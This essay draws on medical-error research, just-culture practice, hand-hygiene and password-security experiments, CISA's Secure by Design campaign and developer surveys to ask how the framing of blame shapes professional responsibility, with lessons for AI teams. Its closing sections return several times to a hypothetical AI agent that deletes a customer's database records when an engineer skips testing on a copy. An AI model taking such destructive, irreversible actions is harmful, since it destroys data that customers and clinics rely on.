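In *Error in Medicine* (1994), the former surgeon Lucian Leape argued that medicine trains people to aim for flawless work and so leaves them with few good ways to deal with their errors. He wanted hospitals to rely less on memory, standardise routine tasks and build in checks that catch errors before they do harm.

In late 1999, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, brought a similar argument to the public in *To Err is Human* (2000). The report opens with three patients: a newspaper's health reporter who died of a chemotherapy overdose, a man who had the wrong leg amputated, and an eight-year-old boy who died in minor surgery after a drug mix-up. The committee behind the report wanted hospitals to respond to such cases by changing the conditions that led to the error, rather than by looking for a culprit. If a nurse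 confuses two drugs that come in nearly identical bottles, disciplining that nurse leaves the same bottles on the shelf for the next one. But the committee also wrote that people must still be vigilant and answer for what they do.

### A disputed number of deaths

The report became famous for its estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. The higher figure came from a study of New York hospitals, where 3.7% of patients suffered an injury from their treatment and 13.6% of those injuries led to death. With 33.6 million hospital admissions nationwide, that gives:

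33,600,000 × 0.037 × 0.136 ≈ 169,000 deaths

Error caused somewhat more than half of the injuries, which brings the total down to about 98,000. The lower figure came from Colorado and Utah, where injuries were rarer and less often fatal.

The share due to error is the weakest part of the calculation, because reviewers have to judge whether better care would have prevented an injury. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) checked the committee's sources and found good support for the rate of injuries, but less clear support for the claim that about half were preventable. Leape had argued in 1993 that the share was 78% rather than 51%, which would raise the toll from about 92,000 to about 140,000 of the 180,000 deaths he was discussing.

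Makary and Daniel (2016) put the toll much higher, at 251,454 a year, which would make medical error the third leading cause of death in the country. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, objected that this figure was only the average of four earlier estimates. Three of the four were based on a total of 35 deaths. They came from studies that were designed to count injuries and stated no method for determining the cause of death. The fourth came from a company that sells hospital ratings, and implied that more than half of all deaths in American hospitals were preventable.

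To show how such studies can go wrong, Shojania and Dixon-Woods describe a patient whose organs are failing. A doctor gives him an antibiotic despite his known allergy, he gets a rash, and he dies a week later of organ failure. The error was preventable but probably did not kill him. Researchers who looked specifically for preventable deaths found that these made up less than 5% of hospital deaths. The largest of their studies put the figure at 3.6%, which would mean about 25,000 deaths a year. Shojania later suggested a range of 15,000 to 35,000, according to Healthy Debate (2019). The higher estimate is still repeated despite the criticism. *Mapping the Second Victim Experience Among Western Nurses*, a February 2026 review of research on nurses, ranks medical error as the third leading cause of death.

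Shojania and Dixon-Woods worry that an inflated death toll makes clinicians less interested in safety, because doctors who cannot believe that their profession causes a third of hospital deaths may dismiss the whole subject. A focus on deaths also draws attention away from drug errors and pressure sores, which cause much suffering but seldom kill. These are good reasons to be wary of the dramatic-failure framing, although neither shows that clinicians who doubted the figures became less careful.

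Many clinicians doubted the Institute of Medicine's estimates of deaths from preventable errors. A contributor to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) wrote that the vast majority of physicians did not believe the numbers and did not want to. In a 2002 survey, 63% of doctors guessed that preventable errors killed 5,000 hospital patients a year or fewer, at most about a ninth of the Institute's lower estimate.

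### What clinicians thought about their own errors

*Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared 1,033 operating-theatre and intensive-care staff in five countries with more than 30,000 airline pilots. Of the medical staff, 60% agreed that they performed effectively at critical times even when tired. Among consultant surgeons, the most senior surgeons in the survey, 70% agreed, compared with 26% of pilots. Almost all the pilots thought that junior colleagues should be able to question senior ones, but only 55% of the consultant surgeons did.

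The intensive-care staff took error seriously as a general problem. Over 94% disagreed that errors don't matter as long as the patient improves, and 90% thought a confidential reporting system was important for safety. Yet about one in three did not acknowledge making errors themselves. An engineer could also agree that skipping tests is dangerous without considering her own skipped tests.

More than half of the 182 intensive-care staff surveyed found mistakes hard to discuss. When asked why many errors go unmentioned, 76% cited personal reputation, 71% the threat of lawsuits, 64% possible discipline by a licensing board and 63% job security. All of them worked at one American hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

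Pilots had not always admitted their limits so readily. Accident investigators had found that most crashes involved poor communication and decisions within the crew, and airlines responded by training crews to recognise the effects of stress and to speak up. Sexton and colleagues report that attitudes and cockpit behaviour both changed after the training. This is encouraging evidence that a profession can learn to admit its limits, but the pilots had practised new habits as well as heard a new explanation of error. The industry also had unusually good material to learn from. Hospital patients usually die one at a time, while air crashes, as Helmreich (2000) points out in *On error management*, are rare, highly visible and exhaustively investigated.

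More than two years after the Institute of Medicine's report, Blendon, DesRoches and Brodie (2002) asked 831 doctors and 1,207 other adults about preventable medical errors that cause serious harm. *Views of practicing physicians and the public on medical errors* reports the survey, and the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Medical Errors* (2002) gives the full results.

| Opinion | Doctors | Public |
|---|---|---|
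| Mistakes by individual professionals are the more important cause | 55% | 55% |
| Mistakes by institutions are the more important cause | 43% | 38% |
| Uncaring professionals are a very important cause | 15% | 47% |
| Overwork, stress or fatigue is a very important cause | 50% | 70% |
| Requiring hospitals to develop systems to avoid errors would be very effective | 55% | 74% |
| Suspending the licences of professionals who make errors would be very effective | 3% | 50% |
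| More malpractice lawsuits would be very effective | 1% | 23% |
| Hospitals should keep their reports of serious errors confidential | 86% | 34% |

Most doctors had not accepted the new explanation. They blamed individuals as often as the public did, but hardly any thought that punishing individuals would help. They may have known from experience that punishment does not prevent mistakes, or they may have been protecting themselves, since 48% had already been named in a malpractice suit. Without a similar survey from before the report, it is impossible to tell whether their views had shifted. *Five Years After to Err is Human* reported in 2005 that most of the public still believed that bad physicians were the main problem and that removing them would solve it.

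The survey also contained an experiment in which practitioners judged someone from their own profession. A surgeon orders an antibiotic without noticing that the patient's record lists an allergy to it. In one version the patient gets a rash and recovers, and in the other he dies. The death had little effect on how responsible doctors thought the surgeon was, with 90% holding him highly responsible when the patient recovered and 95% when he died. But it had a very large effect on whether they thought the patient's side should sue. Among doctors who held the surgeon at least a little responsible, the share in favor of suing rose from 4% to 55%. In the public it rose from 31% to 70%.

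### Silence and excuses

The practical argument for the systems view is that a hospital cannot fix errors it never hears about. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Managed Care, Leape warned that punishment encourages people to cover up. For the same reason, the Institute of Medicine recommended two reporting systems. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to a public system that held them accountable. Staff could report lesser errors and near misses to a confidential one, so that hospitals could find weaknesses before anybody was badly hurt.

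*Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* surveyed 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Of these, 53% agreed that they would rather not report a medication error than be blamed for it, while 45% disagreed.

Observation supports the surveys. *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* (Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods, 2015) draws on 664 hours of watching staff at three English and two African hospitals, and on interviews with 126 people. Trainees at the African hospitals feared corrupt prosecutions and humiliation by their seniors, and the records they wrote did not always match what had happened. Some English staff said that fear of bullying or of damaging their careers had stopped them from raising concerns.

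The same hospitals show how the systems view can become an excuse. At one of the African hospitals, a very sick baby waited hours for fluids and antibiotics. The junior doctor told a senior colleague that the parents had not brought the drugs, and then that the hospital had run out. The senior doctor found the drugs nearby within minutes. The hospital did suffer from shortages, so "nothing is ever available here" sounded reasonable even when it was false. At a meeting about twin babies who had died after a doctor missed his Sunday round, another senior doctor rejected this kind of excuse, saying, "The system may have problems, but you must do your part."

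Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading figures in American patient safety, made a similar complaint in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Pronovost said in Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009) that a decade of not blaming individuals had encouraged people to disclose errors and to accept that hospitals could prevent them. But some clinicians still ignored basic rules, such as cleaning their hands. Hospitals had spent up to ten years on campaigns and gel dispensers, and very few had kept the rate of hand cleaning above 80%. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter wrote that his hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes but would do nothing if he went five years without cleaning his hands.

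He and Pronovost considered "no blame" a useful tool but not a moral principle. Neerukonda (2011) reports in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* that they proposed penalties for people who kept breaking a rule after training and counselling, such as losing the right to practise at the hospital for one or two weeks. They also wanted hospitals to treat doctors and nurses alike. Hospitals that disciplined nurses were reluctant to discipline doctors, because most American doctors were self-employed and could take their patients elsewhere.

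Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, lists six conditions that a hospital should meet before it punishes anyone for breaking a safety rule:

- The problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that following the rule reduces harm.
- Staff have learned about the rule and the evidence for it.
- The hospital has made the rule easy to follow and dealt with any side effects.
- Staff know which behaviour they will have to answer for.
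- The hospital has a fair and open way of checking.

A nurse whose ward has no gel therefore has a good excuse, and a surgeon who walks past three dispensers does not.

Aveling and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the individual from the system this neatly. A hospital's habits consist largely of what its staff do and tolerate, so a doctor who does nothing about a missing drug helps create the system she complains about. Managers help create it too. But Aveling and colleagues also found that people often could not have met the official standard. The English hospitals had so many policies, and changed them so often, that staff could not keep up. It would be unfair to punish someone for breaking a rule her employer had never managed to teach her.

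### A just-culture verdict on one death

James Reason, the psychologist who compared an organisation's defences to Swiss cheese, thought that a blanket amnesty would offend people's sense of justice. He proposed a "just culture", in which people can safely report problems but know which conduct is unacceptable. The engineer and lawyer David Marx turned this idea into three categories, each with its own response:

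- **Human error** is an unintended slip or mistake. The manager consoles the person.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut that the person does not see as risky, like rolling through a stop sign at a quiet junction. The manager coaches the person.
- **Reckless behaviour** is a conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager punishes the person.

Wachter describes a real case, with the names changed, that shows how hard the categories can be to apply. Scott Torrence, 36, hit his head playing basketball and developed a severe headache and dizziness. His rural hospital had no brain scanner, so its emergency doctor twice phoned Jones, a neurologist at a regional hospital, and asked to send Torrence there. Jones refused both times, saying it sounded like a harmless form of vertigo. On the third day the emergency doctor persuaded another doctor at the regional hospital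 to take him. Whoever read his brain scan there missed a subtle abnormality, so the scan appeared normal. That night Torrence was moaning and yelling, and nurses had to restrain him. His new doctor called Jones at home. Jones said an urgent problem was unlikely and he would see Torrence in the morning. By morning Torrence had died of a stroke caused by a torn artery.

The misread scan was probably a human error, since the abnormality was subtle and nobody chose to miss it. Jones's first refusal may also have been a human error, because he had little information and a plausible diagnosis. His last refusal is harder to excuse. By then a colleague had told him Torrence was getting worse, and Jones, the specialist, had still not examined Torrence. If Jones sincerely believed the normal scan made it safe to wait, this was at-risk behaviour, and the hospital should coach him. If he realised Torrence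 might be dying and stayed at home anyway, it was reckless. His words on the telephone suggest that he saw little risk, but Wachter considers the refusal an apparent personal failing that calls for more than sympathy.

The safety experts Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard wrote another set of questions, which includes a "substitution test" of whether people with similar training and experience would probably have made the same mistake. If most neurologists would have waited until morning, Jones passes. The test protects individuals from unfair blame, but it cannot detect a bad habit that everyone shares. The people at NASA who repeatedly approved damaged O-rings would also pass, because their colleagues approved them too.

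At-risk behaviour overlaps with negligence, since the person does not see the risk. A just culture therefore lets managers discuss negligence without threatening anyone. An engineer who skipped a test because the last ten releases went well would get the same coaching whether the agent deleted a customer's records or did nothing wrong. The experiment with the allergic patient suggests that people find this hard to accept, because they want a harsher response when the same mistake ends badly.

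### Guilt and prosecution

Clinicians often blame themselves even when the official explanation is a fault in the system. In 2000 the American doctor Albert Wu coined the term "second victim" for a clinician distressed by an error, the patient being the first victim. *Second Victims in Intensive Care* cites estimates that 10% to 42% of doctors have experienced this, as have 59% of young German doctors in internal medicine and 60% of German nurses. Researchers define the term differently, and some include people who were upset by an unforeseeable incident but had made no mistake. In the worst cases, the guilt and shame can lead to depression and suicidal thoughts, according to The Hospitalist's *When your medical error harmed a patient and you’re wracked with guilt*.

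That article also reports that medicine is moving away from the term. In 2019 relatives of patients who had died after errors argued in the *BMJ* that calling clinicians victims makes the harm sound like bad luck that nobody could have prevented. Krueger objects to "accident" for a very similar reason. The research on second victims is still useful here because it concerns how practitioners feel about their own work. It suggests that many clinicians feel responsible without anybody having to persuade them. But this guilt comes after the harm, and a nurse who feels ashamed may hide her next mistake.

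In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, went to fetch a sedative for a patient but mistakenly took a paralysing drug from an electronic cabinet and injected it. The patient died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as her hospital required. The hospital fired her eight days later, as *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* recounts, and prosecutors later charged her. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of neglecting an impaired adult but acquitted her of reckless homicide. She received three years' probation.

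Picking up the wrong drug was a human error. Vaught had also overridden the cabinet's safeguard, which her defence said nurses there did routinely, and had missed a warning on the vial. In Marx's scheme, those lapses look more like at-risk behaviour than recklessness, and the jury seems to have taken a similar view. But a criminal court can punish negligence, while a hospital with a just culture would respond with coaching.

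Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that nurses feared being blamed for their hospitals' failings even before the verdict, and that managers now had to restore faith in just culture. The fear is understandable because a hospital that promises not to punish honest reports cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. It is much harder to establish how many errors nurses have kept to themselves since the verdict, because a fall in reports could mean that they are making fewer mistakes or admitting fewer.

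### Did patients become safer?

The Institute of Medicine's committee thought it would be irresponsible to expect less than a 50% cut in errors within five years. Progress fell far short. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007 and found no significant fall in harm.

Later results are more encouraging. In 2022, Noel Eldridge and colleagues reported that injuries and complications from hospital care in the United States fell substantially between 2010 and 2019 for several groups of patients. The rate fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays among people treated for heart attacks, and from 204 to 130 among people who had major surgery.

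Hospitals remain dangerous, though. In 2023, David Bates and colleagues reported that 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 involved at least one injury from care, and they judged about a quarter of those injuries preventable. The New York study had found injuries in 3.7% of admissions, but the newer study counted milder injuries and used better methods of finding them, so the higher rate does not mean that care had become six times as dangerous.

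It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new explanation of error. Wachter says systems thinking led to computerised prescribing, bar codes on drugs, simpler procedures and better equipment. A bar code can stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug whatever she believes about who is to blame for errors. If Wachter is right, the structural framing may have protected patients mainly by changing what hospitals bought and required, with little effect on how responsible individual clinicians felt.

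### What AI developers could borrow

Confidential reporting should be useful in almost any AI team. An engineer who stops an agent just before it deletes a live database has learned something valuable, and is more likely to tell her colleagues if she does not expect a reprimand. Wachter's conditions would also work well for a rule that agents must run on a copy of the data first. The firm could reasonably punish someone for skipping this step only after it had provided the copy, explained why it matters, and checked fairly whether people use it.

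Other AI practices would not meet these conditions. Doctors have strong evidence that clean hands prevent infections, but AI developers often have no comparable evidence that passing a particular evaluation makes a model safe. Engineers also disagree about what a careful team would do, so nearly everyone would pass the substitution test and escape blame.

The largest difference between the two professions is how much their members feared blame and felt responsible to begin with. A doctor can lose her licence, and nearly half of the doctors in the 2002 survey had been named in a malpractice suit. AI engineers generally need no licence, and a customer who suffers a loss will usually pursue the company. Employers can still fire engineers, but engineers have less to fear from admitting a mistake, so removing blame may do less to make them speak. A clinician has also usually met the patient. Telling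 a nurse who cannot sleep after an error that the system failed her may help her talk about it. An engineer who has never met a user or felt responsible for one may simply agree that the system was at fault.

Some AI practitioners are closer to the harm. An engineer whose agent deleted a customer's records knows whom she has hurt and can tell her manager the same day, much as Vaught did. But the researchers who trained the agent may work at another company and never learn what it did unless someone reports it to them.

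## Does describing a risk differently change what professionals do?

After years of disappointing hand-cleaning campaigns in hospitals, two management researchers tried changing one word on a sign. Theirs is one of the few experiments to record what professionals did after seeing different descriptions of a risk. Other researchers have run similar experiments with programmers, whose work is closer to that of AI engineers.

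### One word on a hospital sign

For *It's Not All About Me* (2011), Grant and Hofmann randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. The signs read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases", the same sentence with "patients" in place of "you", or the managers' own slogan, "Gel in, wash out". Nobody told the staff about the research. A team that did not know the hypothesis weighed the soap and gel to measure how much people used in two weeks without the signs and two weeks with them.

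| Sign | Share of soap and gel used before | Share used with the sign up |
|---|---|---|
| Protects patients | 37.3% | 54.2% |
| Protects you | 35.5% | 34.0% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38.2% | 40.1% |

Only the sign about patients made a statistically significant difference. But staff could read a sign at one dispenser and use another, and patients may have used some of the gel.

Nine months later, Grant and Hofmann put the two health messages up in eight other units of the same hospital, and trained observers secretly counted how often staff cleaned their hands before or after touching a patient. The rate rose from 80.7% to 89.2% in the units with the sign about patients and stayed at about 80% in the others. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' changes was not (*p* is about 0.15, based on the published counts), which weakens the result. Doctors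 who saw the sign about patients improved the most, from 72% to 93%, but doctors who saw the other sign also improved, from 73% to 88%, and each of these four figures comes from fewer than 30 observations. Both experiments measured the effect for only two weeks, so it may have worn off.

Grant and Hofmann attribute the result to overconfidence, quoting a physician who said "I'm a doctor, I'm protected". People who work among infections every day need to feel safe, so they may look for reasons to think they are. They can also remember many times they skipped washing and stayed well, and if they did fall ill, they could not be sure dirty hands were the cause. A sign that warns them about their own health therefore contradicts their experience. People are less likely to overestimate how safe others are, and clinicians learn to be cautious with patients.

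This is plausible, but Grant and Hofmann did not measure how vulnerable the staff felt. A doctor also seldom finds out which patient caught an infection from her hands, so her experience should make her complacent about the risk to patients too. The sign may have worked simply by reminding staff what their job is for.

An engineer whose last ten releases went well has a similar reason to feel safe. If Grant and Hofmann are right, reminding her of the customers whose records she might lose would change her behavior more than warning her that a failure could get her fired. But their experiment compared two accounts of who gets hurt. Neither hospital sign accused anyone of carelessness, so the experiment did not test the negligence framing, which is about who is at fault.

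### Nobody asked for secure passwords

A website should store each password as a hash, a scrambled version that a thief can't easily turn back into the password, because anyone who steals a database of readable passwords can log in as its users. It should also add a random "salt" to each password before scrambling it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Programmers have known this for decades, and researchers at the University of Bonn wanted to see whether programmers would do it without a reminder.

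In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018), 40 computer science students wrote the registration page for a social network. The researchers asked half of them to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use. Fourteen of the 20 students asked to store passwords securely tried to do so, compared with two of the other 20, both of whom gave up.

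Among the 28 students who handed in insecure work, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer, though they may have said so out of embarrassment. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this claim by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hiring 43 freelancers online. They left one out of the main comparison because he suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers told to store passwords securely, 13 sent a secure first version, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not told. Paying €200 instead of €100 made no significant difference.

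The standard for "secure" was low. Five of the 13 successes scored one point out of seven because they used MD5, an outdated method, without a salt. The instruction may also look more effective than it was, because freelancers could turn the job down after seeing it. The researchers counted 25 of 51 freelancers accepting when the offer mentioned security and 23 of 32 when it did not. If those who knew least about security were the most likely to decline, part of the instruction's apparent effect came from better programmers accepting the job.

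Many freelancers said it was up to the client to request security. When the supposed start-up asked one of them to protect the passwords, he replied, "I cannot find it in requirements," and wanted another €20 to do it. The freelancer who made the offer quoted in the paper's title had already been told to store passwords securely. Students gave similar reasons in interviews. One expected a real company to have someone else who understood security.

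Lack of skill explains only part of this. The researchers asked 18 freelancers who had stored readable passwords to secure them, and 12 then used a hash. The work typically took about three hours. The other six chose methods that give little protection. Three used Base64, which rewrites text in a different alphabet and which anyone can reverse, though one of them thought it "very tough to decrypt". These freelancers accepted the duty once they were given it, but did not know how to carry it out.

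Better tools helped students secure the passwords. Some students used Spring, a programming framework with built-in password protection. Nearly all of those who used it to secure the passwords scored six out of seven, while students who had to write the protection themselves scored between two and six.

The instruction also affected professionals with steady jobs. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) reports on 36 developers recruited from companies. They did better overall than the students and freelancers, but they too wrote significantly more secure code when the task asked for it. They knew they were taking part in research, but this probably matters little, because the team got similar results when it repeated the freelancer study without the pretend start-up (*Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith,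 2022). The results were also similar when 44 freelancers reviewed somebody else's insecure code instead of writing their own.

This is the most consistent evidence that a few words can change what programmers do. But the words also made security part of the job, giving the programmer what Hart's scheme calls role responsibility. A freelancer can deliver what the client wants without feeling any more responsible for the people whose passwords he stores. The researchers did not test whether the freelancers would remember security on a second job.

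The freelancers' descriptions of their own habits often didn't match their work. Thirty said they store passwords securely even when nobody asks, but 14 of those 30 had initially submitted insecure work.

A gentler prompt had much less effect. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), researchers asked some developers to write a specification of what the program must do before coding its password storage. These developers did slightly better than the others (*p* = 0.027). Across the whole study, though, only 38% hashed the passwords and 14% salted them. Having time to think evidently did not lead most of them to consider security.

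### A code of ethics that changed nothing measurable

Professional bodies usually describe their members' duties in a code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, updated its code in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

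Participants imagined they had just become lead programmer at a technology company. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that it rested on high ethical standards. All of them then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of which the researchers had adapted from real dilemmas programmers had posted online. In one, a programmer finds a flaw that could affect a customer, but her managers want to keep quiet until the contract is signed. Seeing the ACM code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any situation, among either students or professionals.

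The experiment doesn't prove that codes are useless. Both groups had read that ethics mattered, so it tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder. It was also too small to detect modest effects. Of the professionals who saw the code, 65% would have told the customer about the flaw, compared with 54% of the others. With about 50 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The professionals who saw the code also didn't do better in every scenario. In another one, 43% of them chose the dishonest option, compared with 38% of the others. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which codes did reduce unethical decisions, and two in which they didn't.

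A 1996 study by Susan Harrington of employees who work with information systems found that codes of ethics had little effect on whether they misused computers. Their tendency to deny responsibility had more. If that holds for AI engineers, a code of ethics would probably do little to change the mind of an engineer who thinks a harm is somebody else's business.

The scenario with the 43% was modelled on "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. In the scenario, a manager proposes similar software for a product that breaks legal limits. In all, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would start writing it, as did 12 of the students. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards was among those 12.

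McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if someone helped them see how their own choices resemble notorious cases. The idea is promising, but the students were not randomly assigned to know about the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Those who follow such news may already have had stronger scruples, and refusing to write the software may have made students more likely to mention the scandal. A proper test would show the story to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The scandal also involved deliberate cheating, so hearing about it might have little effect on an engineer who skips a test and sees nothing wrong with doing so.

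### Villains, victims and vendors

Describing risk as the work of malicious actors should make engineers feel less responsible in software security, if it does so anywhere, because real criminals cause most of the harm there. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) thought it had this effect, and in 2023 began a campaign called Secure by Design to shift attention from attackers to the companies whose products they break into.

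Part of the campaign aimed to change how people talk about security risk. In August 2024, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told an audience of hackers that risk would not fall far "unless we stop talking about the villains and the victims" and demand more of vendors, according to IT Brew's *Relying on market forces won't solve cybersecurity crises* (2024). She wanted people to say "product defects" instead of "vulnerabilities" because she thought the word "vulnerabilities" diffuses responsibility. In another speech, covered in heise online's *US cybersecurity authority*, she said that vendors build in the weaknesses that "open the door to crooks". In this account, vendors are responsible as well as attackers.

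Easterly's *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* compares software to the cars of the 1960s. She wrote that carmakers added seat belts and better brakes after the public learned that unsafe design, as well as driver error, was causing deaths on the road.

The word "defect", however, puts the responsibility on the company, not the person who wrote the code. Lord, Cable and Zabierek made this explicit on the agency's behalf in *Categorically Unsafe Software*. They discuss mistakes such as those that allow SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the program runs them. Drawing on a Google paper, they argue that when developers keep making the same mistake, the fault lies with the tools and practices their employer gives them, and that more training may not be the best remedy. They want companies to adopt tools that make the mistake nearly impossible.

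CISA therefore replaced the malicious-actor framing with something closer to a structural one, which may well explain better why the same flaws recur. But an engineer who learns that her employer ships defective products, and that the repeated defects are not her fault, has no new reason to feel responsible. At most, the campaign gave her a more ambitious question, since Lord and colleagues wanted developers to ask how to prevent all defects of a certain kind instead of how to fix the latest one.

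It is hard to tell whether the new language changed anything. Alongside it, CISA invited companies to sign a pledge with seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords. The pledge had 68 signatories at its launch in May 2024 and about 300 by April 2025. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* asks for a good-faith effort over one year and is not legally binding. After six months, Jack Cable, one of the agency's advisers, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that the pledge was having "significant impacts". Companies also assessed themselves favorably in The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*.

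This evidence can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the pledge, or the effect of the pledge from what the companies would have done anyway. The firms that signed may have been the ones already planning to improve. If the pledge did help, its concrete goals are a more likely reason than the change in wording from "vulnerability" to "defect".

Harsher language had already been tried to some extent, without eliminating the defects it described. In 2007 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, listed 13 kinds of software defect that it called "unforgivable" because programmers knew how to prevent them. Easterly noted that ten of the 13 were still on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses in 2024. This is weak evidence about the effect of CISA's pledge, which was only months old.

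The campaign lost momentum in April 2025, when its leaders, Lord and Zabierek, resigned. TechCentral.ie's *CISA's Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) reports that companies had been urging CISA to scale it back. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Secure by Design Initiative Leaders Resign*, CISA's acting director responded that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that the agency remained committed to the principles.

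The password experiments offer better evidence about the malicious-actor framing, although they weren't designed to test it. Developers hash passwords to protect them from thieves. Yet the reasons Naiakshina and colleagues report for leaving passwords unprotected concern what the client had asked for, how sensitive the data was, and how much time and money the work would take. The first excuse that came to mind was that nobody had told the freelancers to protect the passwords. None of the reported reasons blamed the thief, but the researchers didn't ask who would be at fault after a theft, so some freelancers may have thought the thief would be.

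### Why an instruction worked and a code did not

The sign about patients and the instruction about passwords each concerned a single act, and people saw them when they were about to do it or skip it. The code of ethics covered everything a computing professional might do, and participants had to work out how it applied to a customer with a faulty specification.

But a specific instruction was not enough. "Gel in, wash out" was as specific as the successful sign. It and the warning about the staff's own health hung in the same places as that sign, but neither had a measurable effect. The successful sign also gave staff a reason that they apparently accepted, and the password instruction came from a client who would pay for the result.

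The experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. Grant and Hofmann, like the Bonn researchers, recorded what people did, while McNamara and colleagues recorded what people said they would do. The programmers without the password instruction had heard nothing about security, but everyone in the ethics experiment had heard that ethics mattered, so an effect was harder to find there. A fairer comparison would give one group of developers the code of ethics, another the sentence "Tell the customer about any flaw you find", and a third neither. The researchers would then plant a flaw in the developers' work and see who reported it.

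None of these participants was building an AI system, but the results suggest what might have helped the engineer whose agent deleted a customer's records. Her manager could have written in the request, "Run the agent on a copy first. Clinics keep their appointments in this database." The first sentence would make the test part of her job, and the password experiments suggest that it would account for most of the effect. She would learn from the second who gets hurt if she skips the test. She might still skip it next time if her manager forgets to ask for it.

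## Do the practitioners who fear AI most feel most responsible for it?

A manager can persuade an engineer to run a test even if she has never worried about AI. Worry might lead her to run it without being told, because people who take a danger seriously may come to see preventing it as their job. But it might also make her less likely to act if the danger seems too large and strange for one engineer to affect. Researchers have asked thousands of practitioners what they fear from AI and who should answer for it, but have rarely checked whether those who fear it most also feel most responsible.

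### Two questions in one survey

In January 2018, more than 100,000 developers took a survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Stack Overflow asked them to choose who was most responsible for code that accomplishes something unethical, and who was primarily responsible for considering the ramifications of AI. Packt, a publisher of programming books, gives the answers to the first question, and Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* gives those to the second.

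| Unethical code | Share | AI's ramifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper management | 57.5% | The people creating the AI | 47.8% |
| The person who had the idea | 22.8% | A government or other regulator | 27.9% |
| The developer who wrote it | 19.7% | Prominent industry leaders | 16.6% |
| | | Nobody | 7.7% |

Developers seem much more willing to hold people like themselves responsible when the subject is AI. If Stack Overflow had changed only the description of the problem, this would be a large framing effect.

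But the answer options also differed. The AI question didn't include "upper management", and "the people creating the AI" might include managers, so someone who held managers most responsible in both cases could have contributed to both of the largest figures. The first question was also about blame for something bad, while the second was about a duty to think ahead, and this difference may have affected the answers more than the mention of AI did. In the same survey, 79% of developers felt obliged to consider the ethical implications of their code, according to Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?*, although fewer than 20% held the developer most responsible for unethical code.

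Most importantly, many respondents did not build AI. Almost 60% called themselves back-end developers, who write the parts of a program that users don't see, and about 20% worked on mobile apps (Stack Overflow let them choose several roles). A developer of banking apps is neither one of "the people creating the AI" nor part of upper management, so she could give the most popular answer to both questions without accepting any responsibility herself. Computer Weekly's headline that coders "feel responsible" for AI's impact therefore overstates the survey's findings.

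Data scientists and machine-learning specialists were the developers most concerned about AI in this survey. In *Public Data Release of Stack Overflow's 2018 Developer Survey*, Silge (2018) announced that anyone could download the responses, but warned that they do not perfectly represent the world's developers. A researcher could use them to check whether these specialists named "the people creating the AI" as responsible more often than other developers did.

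### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of people much closer to the technology. In the summer of 2024, the team invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This surprised the team, since developers of other technologies have often passed that responsibility to users.

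The same researchers also wrote down their biggest worry about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, the most common worry, and 9.9% mentioned other misuse. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, while 4.0% mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values. A similar share, 3.0%, mentioned irresponsible developers or users.

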